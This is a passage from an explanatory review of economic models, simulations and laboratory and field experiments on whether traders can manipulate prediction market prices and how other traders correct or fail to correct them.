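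If Bob trusted her, Alice would move the price to 60% even after bad news, because she would lose 8.1 units on average compared with trading honestly but gain 20 outside the market. Bob therefore can't trust a price of 60%. Moving the price to 71% after bad news would cost Alice 20.7, more than the 20 she would gain. After good news, it costs her only 2.8 compared with stopping at 60%, so she goes to 71% only when the news is good. Bob can work this out, so he sells until the price is back at 60% and earns the 2.8 that she gave up.

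The final forecast is right, and Alice has paid to be believed. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable pattern in which her trades depend on what she knows. Chen and colleagues proved that in some cases none exists, because Alice would pay more to mislead Bob after bad news than to be believed after good news. This can happen only if Bob has information too. Even where a separating equilibrium exists, there are other equilibria in which Alice makes the same trade whatever she knows and Bob learns nothing from it. Chen and colleagues give reasons to expect the informative equilibria, including that Alice often does better under them, but they can't rule out the others.

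These results depend on Bob knowing what Alice stands to gain. Chen and colleagues found that when he is unsure whether she has an outside stake, and the stake is large enough, there is no separating equilibrium. In the example, suppose there is an even chance that Alice has no stake. Without a stake, she moves the price to 60% or 40%, according to her news. With one, she can pass as honest by moving it to 60% every time. A price of 60% then means good news only two times in three, so Bob settles on 53%. The lie still pays, because it raises the final price by 13 points at a cost of 8.1, and an honest Alice with good news can't get her full information into the price.

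Uncertainty about the manipulator therefore does harm in Chen and colleagues' model, whereas uncertainty about the manipulator's target helps in Hanson and Oprea's. In Hanson and Oprea's model, other people can learn the truth for themselves, while in Chen and colleagues', Bob can learn it only from Alice. A commenter on Hanson's post asked how an insider whose information nobody else can find could prove that she isn't a manipulator. In Chen and colleagues' model she can do it by overpaying, but only if people know who she is and what she has at stake. They note that anonymous manipulators couldn't earn trust this way.

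### Delaying and bluffing for profit inside the market

Traders who care only about their winnings can also mislead each other. Suppose a question resolves Yes if two tossed coins match. Alice has seen one coin and Bob the other, and the price in an LMSR with b = 100 is 50%. Each thinks the chance of Yes is 50%, so neither expects to profit from a trade.

Alice could reveal her coin by moving the price to 51% for heads or 49% for tails, at an average cost of about 0.02 units. Bob would then know whether the coins match and could collect nearly all of the sponsor's 69 units, so she does better not to reveal it. She could also signal heads when she has seen tails. If Bob has heads and trusts her enough to buy Yes up to 90%, Alice learns that the coins differ and can buy No until the price is nearly zero, for a profit of almost 230 units. Bob can foresee this, so he ignores her signals, and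 the price stays at 50% even though the two of them together know the answer.

Chen and colleagues summarise earlier work, some of it their own, which found that traders' willingness to reveal what they know depends on how their pieces of information fit together. Two people with much the same news each gain by trading first. When the pieces are worth little until somebody combines them, as with the coins, each gains by waiting. *Informed Manipulation* describes a related motive in share markets, where insiders may trade in the wrong direction and accept short-term losses because the added noise hides what they know. This happens when others are unsure whether an insider exists and there are many rounds of trading.

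The economist Michael Ostrovsky studied when the price in such games still ends up right. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, he considered a fixed group of traders who are indifferent to risk and can trade forever, and he identified a condition on the question under which the price converges to the value implied by all their information. This happens in every equilibrium, however much the traders delay and bluff first. Roughly, the condition is that there must be no set of beliefs at which every trader accepts the current price although their pooled information implies a different one. The matching-coins question does not meet this condition. A question that resolves Yes only if both coins are heads does, because anyone who has seen tails knows that Yes is worthless and will sell it at any price above zero. Iyer and colleagues found a corresponding condition for traders who dislike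 risk.

Ostrovsky's result is reassuring about traders who bluff for profit, but it sets no limit on how long the price takes to reflect what traders know, and a real question may close first. The result also doesn't cover traders with something to gain outside the market.

### Why cautious traders undo only part of a push

None of these models tracks the price step by step after someone pushes it. Rasooly and Rozzi built one that does, for risk-averse traders who trade with a constant-product market maker. In the baseline, there are eleven traders with 100 units each and logarithmic utility. Their beliefs are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, and the market maker starts with 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares. In each period, one trader picked at random adjusts her holdings to what is best for her, given her own effect on the price. Once the price has settled at 50%, an outsider buys Yes shares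 until the price reaches 55%.

Rasooly and Rozzi proved that every trader then reacts in a way that lowers the price. Traders who put the probability at 55% or more hold fewer Yes shares, those between 50% and 55% switch from Yes to No, and those at or below 50% buy more No. But averaged over 10,000 runs, these reactions undo only about 40% of the push, leaving the price near 53%. Traders stop buying No shares when the expected gain from another share no longer makes up for the added risk.

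How much of a price push traders undo depends on their wealth. By the formula from Wolfers and Zitzewitz, a trader with wealth w who believes the probability is 50% and sees a price d above that wants roughly 4wd No shares. Moving the market maker's price by d takes roughly 4Ld shares, where L is 1,000 here. If the traders together own W, their purchases undo a fraction W/(L + W) of a small push. With W = 1,100 that is 52%, close to the 52.3% Rasooly and Rozzi got when they simulated eleven traders who all believed the probability was 50%.

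If the sponsor raises L to 10,000 and the same eleven traders take part, they undo only 10% of a five-point push. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a similar effect in very large real markets, where a push of a given size would last longer because it costs more to undo.

The table gives their simulated results when they changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Undone after 3 periods | Undone after 100 periods |
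|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| 21 traders | 16.0% | 57.1% |
| 61 traders | 18.6% | 82.0% |
| All eleven traders believe 50% | 22.7% | 52.3% |
| Price gets 40% of the weight in each trader's belief | 11.2% | 33.0% |
| Price gets 80% of the weight | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| Price gets all the weight | 0% | 0% |

More traders help undo the push mainly because each brings another 100 units. Adding traders has little effect in the first three periods because only one person acts in each, though a busy market gets through those periods sooner. Traders also undo more of the push when they all think 50% is right than when their differing opinions balance at 50%.

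The last three rows describe traders who learn from the price. Before trading, each replaces her belief with a weighted average of that belief and the current price. If she gives the price all the weight, she believes 55% as soon as the price is 55%. No bet then looks profitable to her, so she holds nothing and the price remains at 55%. The same would happen at 5% or 95%, so the price in such a market stays wherever the last push left it.

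This account of learning is crude, because the weight is the same whether hundreds of people produced the price or one stranger moved it a minute ago. The model also contains no true probability, so it describes only how far the price returns to the earlier balance of opinion. If the push happened to move the price towards the truth, that return would make the forecast worse. Rasooly and Rozzi's field experiment could test the predictions about how long pushes last.

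### A whale in a simulated election market

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market that does have a right answer, the true state of an election, which drifts at random. At every step, 100 bettors each receive a noisy reading of it, update their beliefs and place orders against each other. The price moves according to whether buyers or sellers dominate. One more bettor, a whale, holds a fixed belief of 60%, ten points above the expected true value. Smart and colleagues varied the whale's share of all the money in the market in steps of a tenth and ran each version 100 times.

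The whale needed about 40% of the money before the price error became substantial, which made it about 67 times as rich as the average bettor. Smart and colleagues took this as a sign of resilience. They also derived a formula for where the price settles:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's own error

The price here is again the wealth-weighted average of beliefs, so the 40% figure shouldn't be read as a general threshold. A whale with 40% of the money and a ten-point error shifts the price by four points, which is hard to see in simulations where the typical error without a whale ranged from 7 to 30 points, depending on the settings. A whale with only 10% of the money shifts a 50% price by five points if he bets as if Yes were certain, which someone trading to mislead can choose to do. In a thin market with eleven other bettors who have 100 units each, he would need 122 units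 to hold 10% of the money.

Smart and colleagues then let the bettors herd by mixing the current price into their beliefs. In a market where the whale held 30% of the money, weak and moderate herding had little effect on how fast the price recovered from a shock. When bettors relied entirely on the price, recovery slowed and the price began to swing. Stubborn bettors, who are slow to absorb new readings, also prolonged the error.

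Herding also makes the price settle further from the correct value. If bettors respond to fresh readings at once but give the price a weight h, the same reasoning gives an error of ρΔ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − h)), where ρ is the whale's share and Δ is the whale's own error. For ρ = 0.3 and Δ = 10 points, the price is off by 3 points without herding, 4.6 at h = 0.5 and 10 at h = 1. As in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, moderate reliance on the price does limited damage, but complete reliance lets one trader set the price.

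Well-informed bettors earned more when the whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea's argument requires. But Smart and colleagues fixed the number of bettors and the quality of their information, so those profits couldn't attract anyone new or pay for more research. Hanson and Oprea, in turn, left out limits on traders' money, since nobody in a model like Kyle's runs short of it. A long, well-publicised election market probably has time to attract new money. An obscure question with a dozen traders is closer to the simulation, and perhaps worse off, because its traders don't receive fresh and fairly accurate readings at every step as the simulated bettors did.

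The simulation also uses an order-matching system with no automated market maker, and its bettors ignore their own effect on the price. Its whale bets according to its beliefs, doesn't wait for a quiet hour, and gains nothing from the price itself. Smart and colleagues suggest limiting trade sizes in election markets, which would reduce a whale's weight in the average but would also restrict a rich trader who happened to be right.

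### Does a jump in the price look like a mistake or like news?

When the price goes from 50% to 55%, the other traders have to guess why. In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders know how often manipulators appear and discount orders by the right amount. Many of Rasooly and Rozzi's simulated traders give the price a fixed weight, whatever moved it. In the Knowledge Problem blog post *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend*, the writer agrees with Hanson and Oprea about the long run but asks how an observer could tell a manipulator from a rich trader who just has a different estimate.

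The economist Christoph Siemroth modelled traders who can pay for information before investing, and found that wealthier traders have more reason to buy it because they have more at stake. He concluded that giving wealthy traders more weight might improve a forecast, provided they didn't start out worse informed than everyone else.

Doubt of this kind reduces the profit that corrective traders can expect. Suppose that one of them thinks there is a 40% chance the buyer knew the true probability to be 60%, and that otherwise 50% is still right. Her best estimate is 54%. With b = 100, selling from 55% down to 54% earns her 0.02 units on average, compared with 0.50 if she were sure the buyer was manipulating the price. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the buyer was informed, her best estimate is 55%, which is already the price, so she has no reason to trade. A moderate suspicion that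 a manipulator might be informed is therefore enough to stop others from betting against him.

The size and speed of a price push affect how suspicious it looks. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes fade because nobody finds them credible, and that medium-sized ones would have the largest lasting effect, though they didn't test this. Bayesian Investor similarly argued in 2004 that an experienced speculator would move a price patiently, at lower cost, rather than drive it from 55 to 10 at once.

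An independent source of information reduces the guesswork, so Rasooly and Rozzi expected pushes to fade faster on questions that also appear on Metaculus.

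## Laboratory experiments on whether manipulation makes prices less accurate

In a laboratory, the researcher decides what is true, gives each trader a clue, and pays some of them to mislead the rest. She can then compare the market price with the best estimate the clues allow. This comparison is impossible for a real election, because the right probability stays unknown even after the result. The researcher can also vary the factors on which economic models differ, such as how much money the manipulator has and whether the other traders know about him.

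Manipulation can distort the price, and it can also lead people who rely on the price to make worse decisions. In one experiment the price stayed accurate, but people relying on it still chose badly because they feared that someone had tampered with it.

### Manipulators who paid for their own pushes

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an early test in 2006, using a design that Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder introduced in 1988. A share will pay one of three amounts. The experimenters tell half the traders one amount it won't pay, and the other half the other wrong amount. No trader knows the payout, but any two from different halves could work it out together.

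In an experiment that Veiga and Vorsatz (2008) report in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. These traders bid more, but the others offset their bids and the market stayed as accurate as before. Deck and colleagues attribute this to the other traders knowing which way the manipulators would push the price. Traders in Hanson and Oprea's model also discount buying that they expect.

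Researchers disagree about how accurate the prices were without manipulators. Deck and colleagues write that these prices correctly identified the payout, but *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists the same experiment among several that found substantial mispricing. If the prices were already well off, manipulators could not have reduced their accuracy as much.

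*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) added people who watched the market but couldn't trade. A share paid either 0 or 100, and each trader received a clue that was right two times in three. The observers received no clues and earned a fixed sum if they guessed the payout correctly. Prices only partly reflected the traders' clues but still helped the observers guess better than chance.

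In a second version, some traders had a common target, 0 or 100, and earned a bonus that rose with the share of observers who guessed it. They tried to move the price, but Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers became less accurate.

Three features of the design made harm less likely or harder to detect. The manipulators bore their own trading losses but shared the benefit of any push, so each had a reason to leave the pushing to the others. Their target was also unrelated to the truth, so if the two payouts were equally likely, they were pushing towards the right answer about half the time. Finally, as Deck and colleagues point out, a yes-or-no guess doesn't show how confident the observer is. A push that cut the price from 90 to 60 could have left every guess unchanged.

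### Buyers and sellers who follow a script

Veiga and Vorsatz replaced the paid manipulator with a computer program. At Maastricht University, 432 students traded in 36 sessions of twelve. A share was worth 125, 375 or 525 units, and each student began every five-minute round with four shares and a loan of 25,000 units. They traded through an order book and couldn't sell shares they didn't own.

The program had no information about the share's value. From 25 seconds into the round, it bid above the best standing offer until it had bought ten shares, about a fifth of what the students held. It then sold everything and stopped 50 seconds before the close. The students knew that an uninformed program was trading, but not what it would do.

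Veiga and Vorsatz tested the robot with three ways of spreading information among twelve students. Either six students were each told one value the share did not have, all twelve were, or four were told the exact value and the other eight were told nothing. The robot never changed the final price by a statistically significant amount. It raised the average price over the round in only one case, when four students knew the exact value and the share was worth the lowest amount, 125. The average price was then 303 with the robot and 234 without it, and by the last trade the price was 237 with the robot and 213 without it.

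That result is weak evidence on its own. Veiga and Vorsatz compared average prices in nine situations, and this one narrowly passed their 5% test, with a one-sided p-value of 0.046. If the robot had no effect, at least one of nine independent tests would still pass 37% of the time.

Their earlier experiment, *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market*, makes the result more believable. Three of the twelve students knew the share's value, and the robot bought ten shares in a market where the students started with only 24, two each. When the share was worth little, the robot raised even the final price. Some uninformed students took its purchases for news and bid the price up further, and the informed students could not bring it back down once they had sold their shares. The later market had twice as many shares and one more informed trader, so either change could explain why the effect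 shrank.

The robot also made money. A student who never traded would have earned 1,367 units per round on average. The robot earned between 1,391 and 1,502, depending on how the experimenters had distributed the information, while the uninformed students averaged about 1,230. Losses may therefore not drive manipulators out, although the robot's success depended on other people mistaking its buying for a sign of knowledge.

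Buckley, O'Brien and McGrath (2013), in *An Investigation of the Effect of Malicious Manipulations on Prediction Market Performance*, ran an experiment as part of a finance course. Each week for ten weeks, 67 undergraduates traded in eight markets on the Friday prices of assets such as crude oil and the Dow Jones share index. Trading ran from Monday morning to Wednesday afternoon. Students could earn up to 1% of their course marks each week, half for making at least five trades and half for how well they did compared with their classmates.

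In half of the 72 markets that produced data, four fake traders spent all their play money on selling, which cut the forecast by 6%. The students didn't know this. The finished analysis found that the fake sales made forecasts less accurate, but that other traders quickly reduced the effect.

These students could look up the current price of oil or the Dow, so a forecast that had suddenly dropped 6% below it was easy to recognise as a mistake. Traders in thin markets often have no such price to check against.

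### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues tested what happens when a manipulator has plenty of money and doesn't care about losing it, and they deliberately designed the experiment to favour the manipulator. Eight traders each began every three-minute period with 300 units and one clue about whether a share would pay 100 or nothing. As in Oprea and colleagues' experiment, each clue had a two-in-three chance of being right. Each clue therefore doubles the odds of the payout it points to, so if six clues point to 100 and two to nothing, the odds of a payout of 100 are 16 to 1 and the right price is 94. Traders used an order book and could sell shares they didn't own if they set aside enough money to cover the payout.

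The manipulator knew the outcome and had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. Thirty forecasters watched the market and divided 100 units between the two outcomes. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much they put on the wrong outcome, so his trading profits and losses did not affect it. He received $6.25 for the period if they split their money evenly and $12.50 if they put all of it on the wrong outcome. Four people took turns in this role, in 16 of the 20 periods. Everyone else knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which periods.

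The correlation between the average price in each period and the right price was 0.69 and 0.59 in two sessions without manipulators, and 0.02 in the session with them, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Deck and colleagues gave traders in one of the sessions without manipulators extra money to test whether cash alone made a difference.

The damage looks smaller in the prices themselves. Without a manipulator, the average price was 61 when the share turned out to be worthless and 71 when it paid 100, so readers had only a ten-point gap to go on. With a manipulator, the averages were 55 and 59. The manipulators narrowed the gap, but the average price was still higher when the share paid 100. When the share was worthless, the average price was slightly closer to the truth with a manipulator than without one.

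The others probably failed to correct the price because they were too unsure to use the money they had. Each had a single clue that was wrong a third of the time, and a price near 55 gave them little reason to suspect a problem. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the failure. At a price of 60, the manipulator's 1,200 units would buy 20 shares, and the eight traders together had enough to sell 56.

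The forecasters did no better than chance. Ten of them had been forecasters before, ten had been traders and ten were new. The experienced groups' bets were almost unrelated to the outcome. The newcomers' bets had a correlation of −0.51 with the outcome, meaning they tended to put more money on the wrong side.

Some forecasters found that the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell was more informative than the price. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers, so the balance still differed according to the true outcome, while the average price no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. The five forecasters who earned the most followed the balance of offers, and the five who earned the least followed the price.

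Deck and colleagues found about 26 trades in a period with a manipulator and 16 in a period without one. They suggest treating a jump in trading as a warning of manipulation and then looking at the standing offers. They also ask whether a cleverer manipulator would exploit people who read the market this way. That wouldn't be hard on a platform where traders can post offers for free and withdraw them before anyone accepts.

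The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, although they had no reason to try to profit. The other traders lost 9% of their money on average, or 216 units a period, which equals 18% of a manipulator's stake. Unlike Hanson and Oprea's manipulator, these manipulators had the advantage of knowing the outcome.

There was only one session of each type, so these results come from a single group of eight traders who faced a manipulator. The twenty periods are not independent tests because the same people traded in all of them. This group may have been worse at trading than the others, but that is unlikely to explain all of the results, given the size of the drop and the fact that nearly all the forecasters failed.

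### When readers distrust a good price

In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) designed a market that works very well when nobody interferes, so that any damage from manipulation would show. They ran 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, each with eight traders, four "managers" and 14 trading periods, making 196 markets in total.

One of three answers, X, Y or Z, was true, and a share in each answer paid 10 units if that answer was true. As in Plott and Sunder's design, half the traders could rule out one wrong answer, and the other half could rule out the other. They traded for two minutes through an order book. The managers saw the prices of completed trades but not the standing offers that had helped Deck and colleagues' best forecasters. They then voted on which answer to act on. Each manager earned 400 units if the group chose the right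 answer, lost 400 if it chose a wrong one, and earned 100 if it declined to act.

In about half the markets, two traders from the same half of the group gained 1,000 units if the managers chose the answer that those two knew to be false, and lost 400 if the managers chose either of the other answers. These manipulators had no more money to trade with than anyone else. In seven of the sessions, everyone knew whether a market contained manipulators. In the other seven, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that it did.

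Two manipulators can hide the answer from some of the other traders. Suppose Y is true, four traders know that X is false, and four others know that Z is false. All eight are willing to buy Y, but only four are willing to buy X and four to buy Z, so Y becomes the most expensive share and reveals the answer. Now suppose that two of the traders who know X is false pretend to want it and buy only X. X and Y then have six buyers each and Z has two. Everyone can rule out Z, but the four traders who already knew it was false have learned nothing.

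By this reasoning, two manipulators can hide the truth by producing a tie, but they can't make the false answer look better. The actual prices were a little more informative than this predicts, since the right share was still the most expensive in roughly seven out of ten manipulated markets. The table gives the managers' earnings as if each vote had decided the outcome. The last two rows show the earnings from always following the price, calculated from how often the price was right.

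| Market | Right share had the highest price | Votes for the highest-priced answer | Earnings from always following the price | Managers' actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% | 343 | 312 |
| No manipulators, but people thought there might be | 95% | 76% | 374 | 237 |
| Two manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% | about 200 | below 100 |
| Two manipulators, but people weren't sure | 68% | 58% | about 140 | below 100 |

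The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. The price was right as often as in the first row, but managers followed it less and gave up 37% of what they could have earned. Some voted to do nothing, and others voted against the price.

The managers did even worse in manipulated markets, where they would have earned more by ignoring the market and collecting the safe 100. When they knew that manipulators were present, they cast 30% of their votes for an answer other than the one with the highest price. They distrusted the price too much, because following it pays more than taking the safe 100 if the highest-priced answer is right more than 62.5% of the time, and it was still right more often than that.

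The managers could also have been more selective about which prices they followed. In 28 of the 112 manipulated markets, the highest price was at least four times the next highest, and it was right in 25 of those. The managers had some sense of which prices to trust. In the four sessions where the highest price was always right despite the manipulators, they followed it with at least 75% of their votes, compared with between 34% and 69% in the other ten sessions.

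Telling everyone about the manipulators raised the share of manipulated markets in which the right answer had the highest price from 68% to 75%. This helped less than it had in the 2006 experiment, where traders knew which way the manipulators would push prices. Here they knew only that someone was pushing. Traders who couldn't rule out X themselves had the most need to know that it was the false favourite.

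The two traders profited from manipulating, averaging 605 units when everyone knew about them and 667 when people weren't sure. They would have had 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly. Most of the gain came from the managers' votes, because about a quarter of those votes went to the false answer.

Choo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, published in 2020, that compared markets with groups of people who talked to each other. When some participants had a reason to mislead, the markets did better than the groups. Even so, both participants and outsiders reported more trust in the groups.

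### Experiments with scoring rules

The paid manipulators in Deck's and Choo's experiments had to find somebody willing to trade with them. The closest laboratory work on automated market makers is Jian and Sami's *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2012), which used market scoring rules, the family that includes the LMSR. It compared a version in which traders state a new probability with one in which they buy and sell shares, and found no significant difference in performance. The two versions are mathematically the same rule in Hanson's formulation, but people could easily have treated them differently.

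Jian and Sami studied manipulation in which traders delay or bluff to make more money inside the market, as in the matching-coins example. Nobody paid the traders to mislead outsiders. The experiments included traders who took turns in a fixed order and traders who could act at any time.

With fixed turns, the theory was partly right. When the clues were worth most in combination, traders delayed more and the price took longer to reflect what they knew, but they didn't bluff more. When anyone could trade at any time, the theory's predictions failed and prices were less accurate than with fixed turns. Real platforms let people trade at any time, so the models of delay and bluffing are least reliable there.

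Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2023), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, found another weakness, involving the sponsor. Ostrovsky's condition, under which prices eventually reflect everything traders know, assumes that each trader can put an exact probability on the event. Suppose instead that a trader can say only that the chance is between 40% and 60%, and judges every bet by its worst case. If the price is 45%, buying and selling both lose money in her worst case, so she doesn't trade and her information stays out of the price. If the price is 20%, she buys.

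The market maker's opening price can therefore affect how much information the market collects. Galanis and colleagues proved this for traders who dislike such uncertainty, and their laboratory markets supported the result. Someone who wants a poor forecast might get one without trading if he can choose the opening price.

Choo and colleagues propose testing the LMSR next in their own set-up, with paid manipulators and managers. Some of the likely differences can be calculated from the formula. Suppose Deck and colleagues' traders had faced an LMSR with b equal to 10 shares, each paying 100, which would limit the sponsor's loss to 693 units. A manipulator who spent all his 1,200 units on Yes would raise the price from 50 to 85. If 50 was the correct price, the other traders could bring it back there for 530 units and expect to gain 335, without having to find anyone still willing to buy at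 85.

One drawback of a pure automated market maker is that it has no standing offers from traders, which the most successful forecasters used when the price had stopped being informative. On a platform such as Manifold, which combines a formula with users' own offers, readers would still have some of that information.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who tried to mislead | Effect on the price | Effect on readers |
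|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006 | Traders with a bonus for a high price, who bore their own losses | None on accuracy | No readers took part |
| Oprea and colleagues | Traders with a bonus for observers' guesses, who bore their own losses | No loss of information | None found |
| Veiga and Vorsatz | A robot that bought a fifth of the shares, then sold | Higher average in one of nine cases, final price unchanged | No readers took part |
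| Buckley and colleagues | Four fake sellers, unknown to the traders | Less accurate at first, then partly corrected | No readers took part |
| Deck and colleagues | One trader with a third of the money and no concern for losses | Lost nearly all relation to the right price | No better than chance, newcomers worse |
| Choo and colleagues | Two of eight traders, with ordinary budgets and a large bonus | Right answer on top in 68–75% of markets, down from 93–95% | Did worse than by ignoring the market |

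The manipulators' share of the money explains only part of the pattern. Deck and colleagues' manipulator held a third of the money, while Choo and colleagues' two manipulators together held a quarter, with each holding no more than any other trader. The whale simulated by Smart and colleagues moved the price in proportion to its share of the money, but Deck's and Choo's manipulators could also choose when and how to trade.

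The manipulators' incentives fit the results better. In the two experiments that found no harm, manipulators had to weigh each attempt to move the price against their own trading losses. Deck and colleagues removed that cost, and Choo and colleagues made it small. A manipulator in Choo's market could lose at most about 250 units by trading, but he gained 1,400 more from a successful deception than from a correct vote. In real markets, someone with a large side bet is closer to Choo's manipulators, while someone who wants a flattering headline may be closer to those in the earlier experiments.

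The manipulators' goals also mattered. In the 2006 experiment, they always wanted a higher price, and other traders could allow for that. Oprea and colleagues' manipulators had a target unrelated to the truth, so their trades were sometimes harmless. Deck's and Choo's manipulators wanted to mislead people who relied on the price, and they knew enough to push it away from the truth each time. They resembled an insider hiding something, such as a manager who knows that a project will be late. A candidate's supporters are easier to discount because they always want a higher price.

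The experiments also differ in how much the market could reveal. In Choo's design, the traders' clues together gave the exact answer, and separate shares for each answer made it easy to read from prices. Deck and colleagues' eight clues could all be wrong, and prices were inaccurate even without manipulation. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations* notes that separate shares aren't enough when the clues can't fully settle the question, since another experiment of that type also failed to collect what traders knew. Most questions on real prediction markets also can't be fully settled by what traders know.

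Finally, the results depend on the measure used. Veiga and Vorsatz's robot appears harmless when accuracy is judged by the final price, but not always when it is averaged over the round. The final price matters to a sponsor who checks the market only at the end, but a journalist may quote the price at any time. Similarly, Choo's markets without manipulators appear to perform very well when judged by their prices, but much worse when judged by how managers used those prices.

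Manipulators did not make the price measurably more accurate in any of these experiments, although Hanson and Oprea's theory says they can. The experiments couldn't have produced the extra research that the theory relies on, because the number of traders was fixed and traders couldn't look for information beyond the clues they were given.

### Students, short sessions and a market that runs for months

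Laboratory markets are thin in the sense that they have only eight or twelve traders, but their errors are much easier to correct than those of a small question on a public platform. Everybody watches the market from start to finish. The experimenters supply the money, explain the rules and guarantee that the question will settle correctly a few minutes later, so a trader who corrects an error doesn't have to tie up money for a year or worry about how someone will interpret the wording. In Deck and colleagues' markets without a manipulator, traders made 16 trades in three minutes, more than many small questions get in a month.

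If a manipulator succeeds even in those conditions, that is worrying for a market of ten people who check it once a week. A failed attempt is less reassuring, because the traders who defeated it were paying attention and traders elsewhere may not be.

Long-running markets have some protection against manipulation that laboratory markets lack. News can contradict a false price, and traders can read other forecasts, argue in the comments, look up who made a large bet or bring in a friend who knows the subject. Of the six experiments, Buckley and colleagues' comes closest to these conditions, with three-day markets and publicly known asset prices, and its traders undid much of what the fake sellers had done.

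Using student volunteers is a smaller problem than it may seem. The manipulators were also inexperienced students, and Choo and colleagues found no systematic change in prices or votes as people gained practice over the 14 periods. But the stakes were low. Deck and colleagues' traders began each period with the equivalent of $1.50, while a manipulator could earn several times that by misleading the forecasters. A professional trader with a lot of money at risk might study the pattern of trades more carefully.

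Real traders also choose which questions to trade on, and the few who trade on an obscure question often do so because they know something about it or care how it turns out. Such a market could therefore have traders who are better at correcting prices, more manipulators, or both. Laboratory experiments remove this self-selection by assigning roles to students at random.

Laboratory experiments are least informative about how long manipulation distorts prices. A distortion that lasts two minutes of a three-minute trading period has no clear equivalent in a market that stays open until next year. There, the correction may take two-thirds of the year or an afternoon, depending on how often traders check the price. Only manipulating prices in live markets, where traders are free to ignore the change, can settle how long correction takes.

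## Field experiments that pushed prices at random

Suppose a trader buys heavily in an election market and pushes the price from 50% to 55%, and a week later it is 51%. Other traders may have undone most of the push. Or the candidate may have had a bad week that would have lowered the price to 46% without the purchase, in which case the full push remains. We can't tell from a case history which explanation is right, because nobody sees what the price would have been without the purchase.

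Random assignment separates the effect of pushing a price from the effect of news. If an experimenter takes several hundred markets and randomly chooses which prices to push up and which to push down, good and bad news falls about equally on both groups. Apart from chance, any gap between the groups' average prices a month later comes from the pushes. Pushing in both directions also makes the gap twice as large as it would be between pushed and untouched markets. But prices drift as news arrives, so chance differences grow with time, and finding a small effect after two months takes a lot of markets.

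### Racetrack bets that disappeared before the race

The economist Colin Camerer first tried pushing prices at random in horse-race betting. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), he paired horses with similar odds, bet $500 or $1,000 on one horse in each pair, and then cancelled the bet.

Winning bettors at a racetrack share the pool, so the odds on a horse depend only on its share of the money. If $5,000 of a $100,000 pool is on one horse, another $1,000 raises its share from 5% to 5.9%, and cancelling that bet returns it to 5%. Camerer's experiment therefore tests whether other bettors responded to the shorter odds by moving their own money before he cancelled. His bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Rasooly and Rozzi report that he cancelled after about 12 minutes and that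 the effect was gone within about 20.

In a working paper of the same title, Camerer (1996) concluded from this result that bettors had not mistaken his bets for information. The published version instead suggests that some bettors did and others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. That explanation is less reassuring for a thin market, where the few bettors present may all react in the same way.

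A large early bet also looks less informative at a racetrack than it would elsewhere. Rhode and Strumpf point out in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006) that every further dollar bet on a horse reduces its backers' winnings, so someone with inside knowledge waits until the last moment to bet. In a prediction market, a trader's price is fixed when she buys, so she has no such reason to wait, and other people can more easily believe that a sudden purchase reflects real information. Rasooly and Rozzi add that races are repeated, so bettors probably agree more about what the odds should be.

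### Two linked markets on the 2000 election

The economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf moved the experiment to the Iowa Electronic Markets, where about a thousand active traders were betting real money on the 2000 US presidential election. Accounts could hold between $5 and $500. One type of share paid out if a candidate won the most votes nationally, and another paid according to the candidate's percentage of the vote.

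One of the two economists made eleven trades, roughly ten days apart, starting 110 days before the election. The last digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index determined which party he favoured. Four trades were in the winner market only, three in the vote-share market only, and four in both, for a total of 15 bets counting each market separately. He traded at 8 pm or 11:15 pm, when few people were watching and nobody could easily rule out late news. The bets totalled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. A typical bet equalled 28% of an average day's trading in the winner market and 181% in the vote-share market.

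On average, the price moved 4% in the intended direction within half an hour, or two cents on a 50-cent share. Half of that move was gone after two hours and all of it within twelve. When trades were made in both markets at once, their effects took about a day to fade. That makes sense if traders were looking for signs of inside information, since someone with real news would buy in both places. The effects of the last five trades also lasted about a day, although the market was much larger by then. Rhode and Strumpf found this surprising and wondered whether people who joined late were less experienced.

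Rhode and Strumpf used the second market to test why prices came back. If traders had mistaken a purchase in one market for news about the election, they should have bought in the other as well. In the seven single-market trades, the price in the other market rose by about half a percent and then fell back within 45 minutes. If no one had been watching, the other price would also have held steady, but the pushed price would not have come back. Rhode and Strumpf conclude that traders were watching and did not mistake the purchases for news.

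That test is weaker than it looks for the four trades, out of seven, that were made in the winner market. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that, with 25 days to go, a one-cent rise in the Democratic vote-share price went with a rise of about eight cents in the price of a Democratic win. A typical push of 2.5 cents in the winner market would therefore have moved the vote-share price by well under a cent, even if everyone had believed the new price. Most of the evidence comes from the three pushes in the vote-share market.

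Eleven trades in one election don't provide much evidence about lasting effects either. After two hours, Rhode and Strumpf could no longer distinguish the remaining 2% from zero. Campaign news adds more noise to prices each day, so they had little chance of detecting an effect of about a cent that lasted for weeks.

### 817 markets on Manifold

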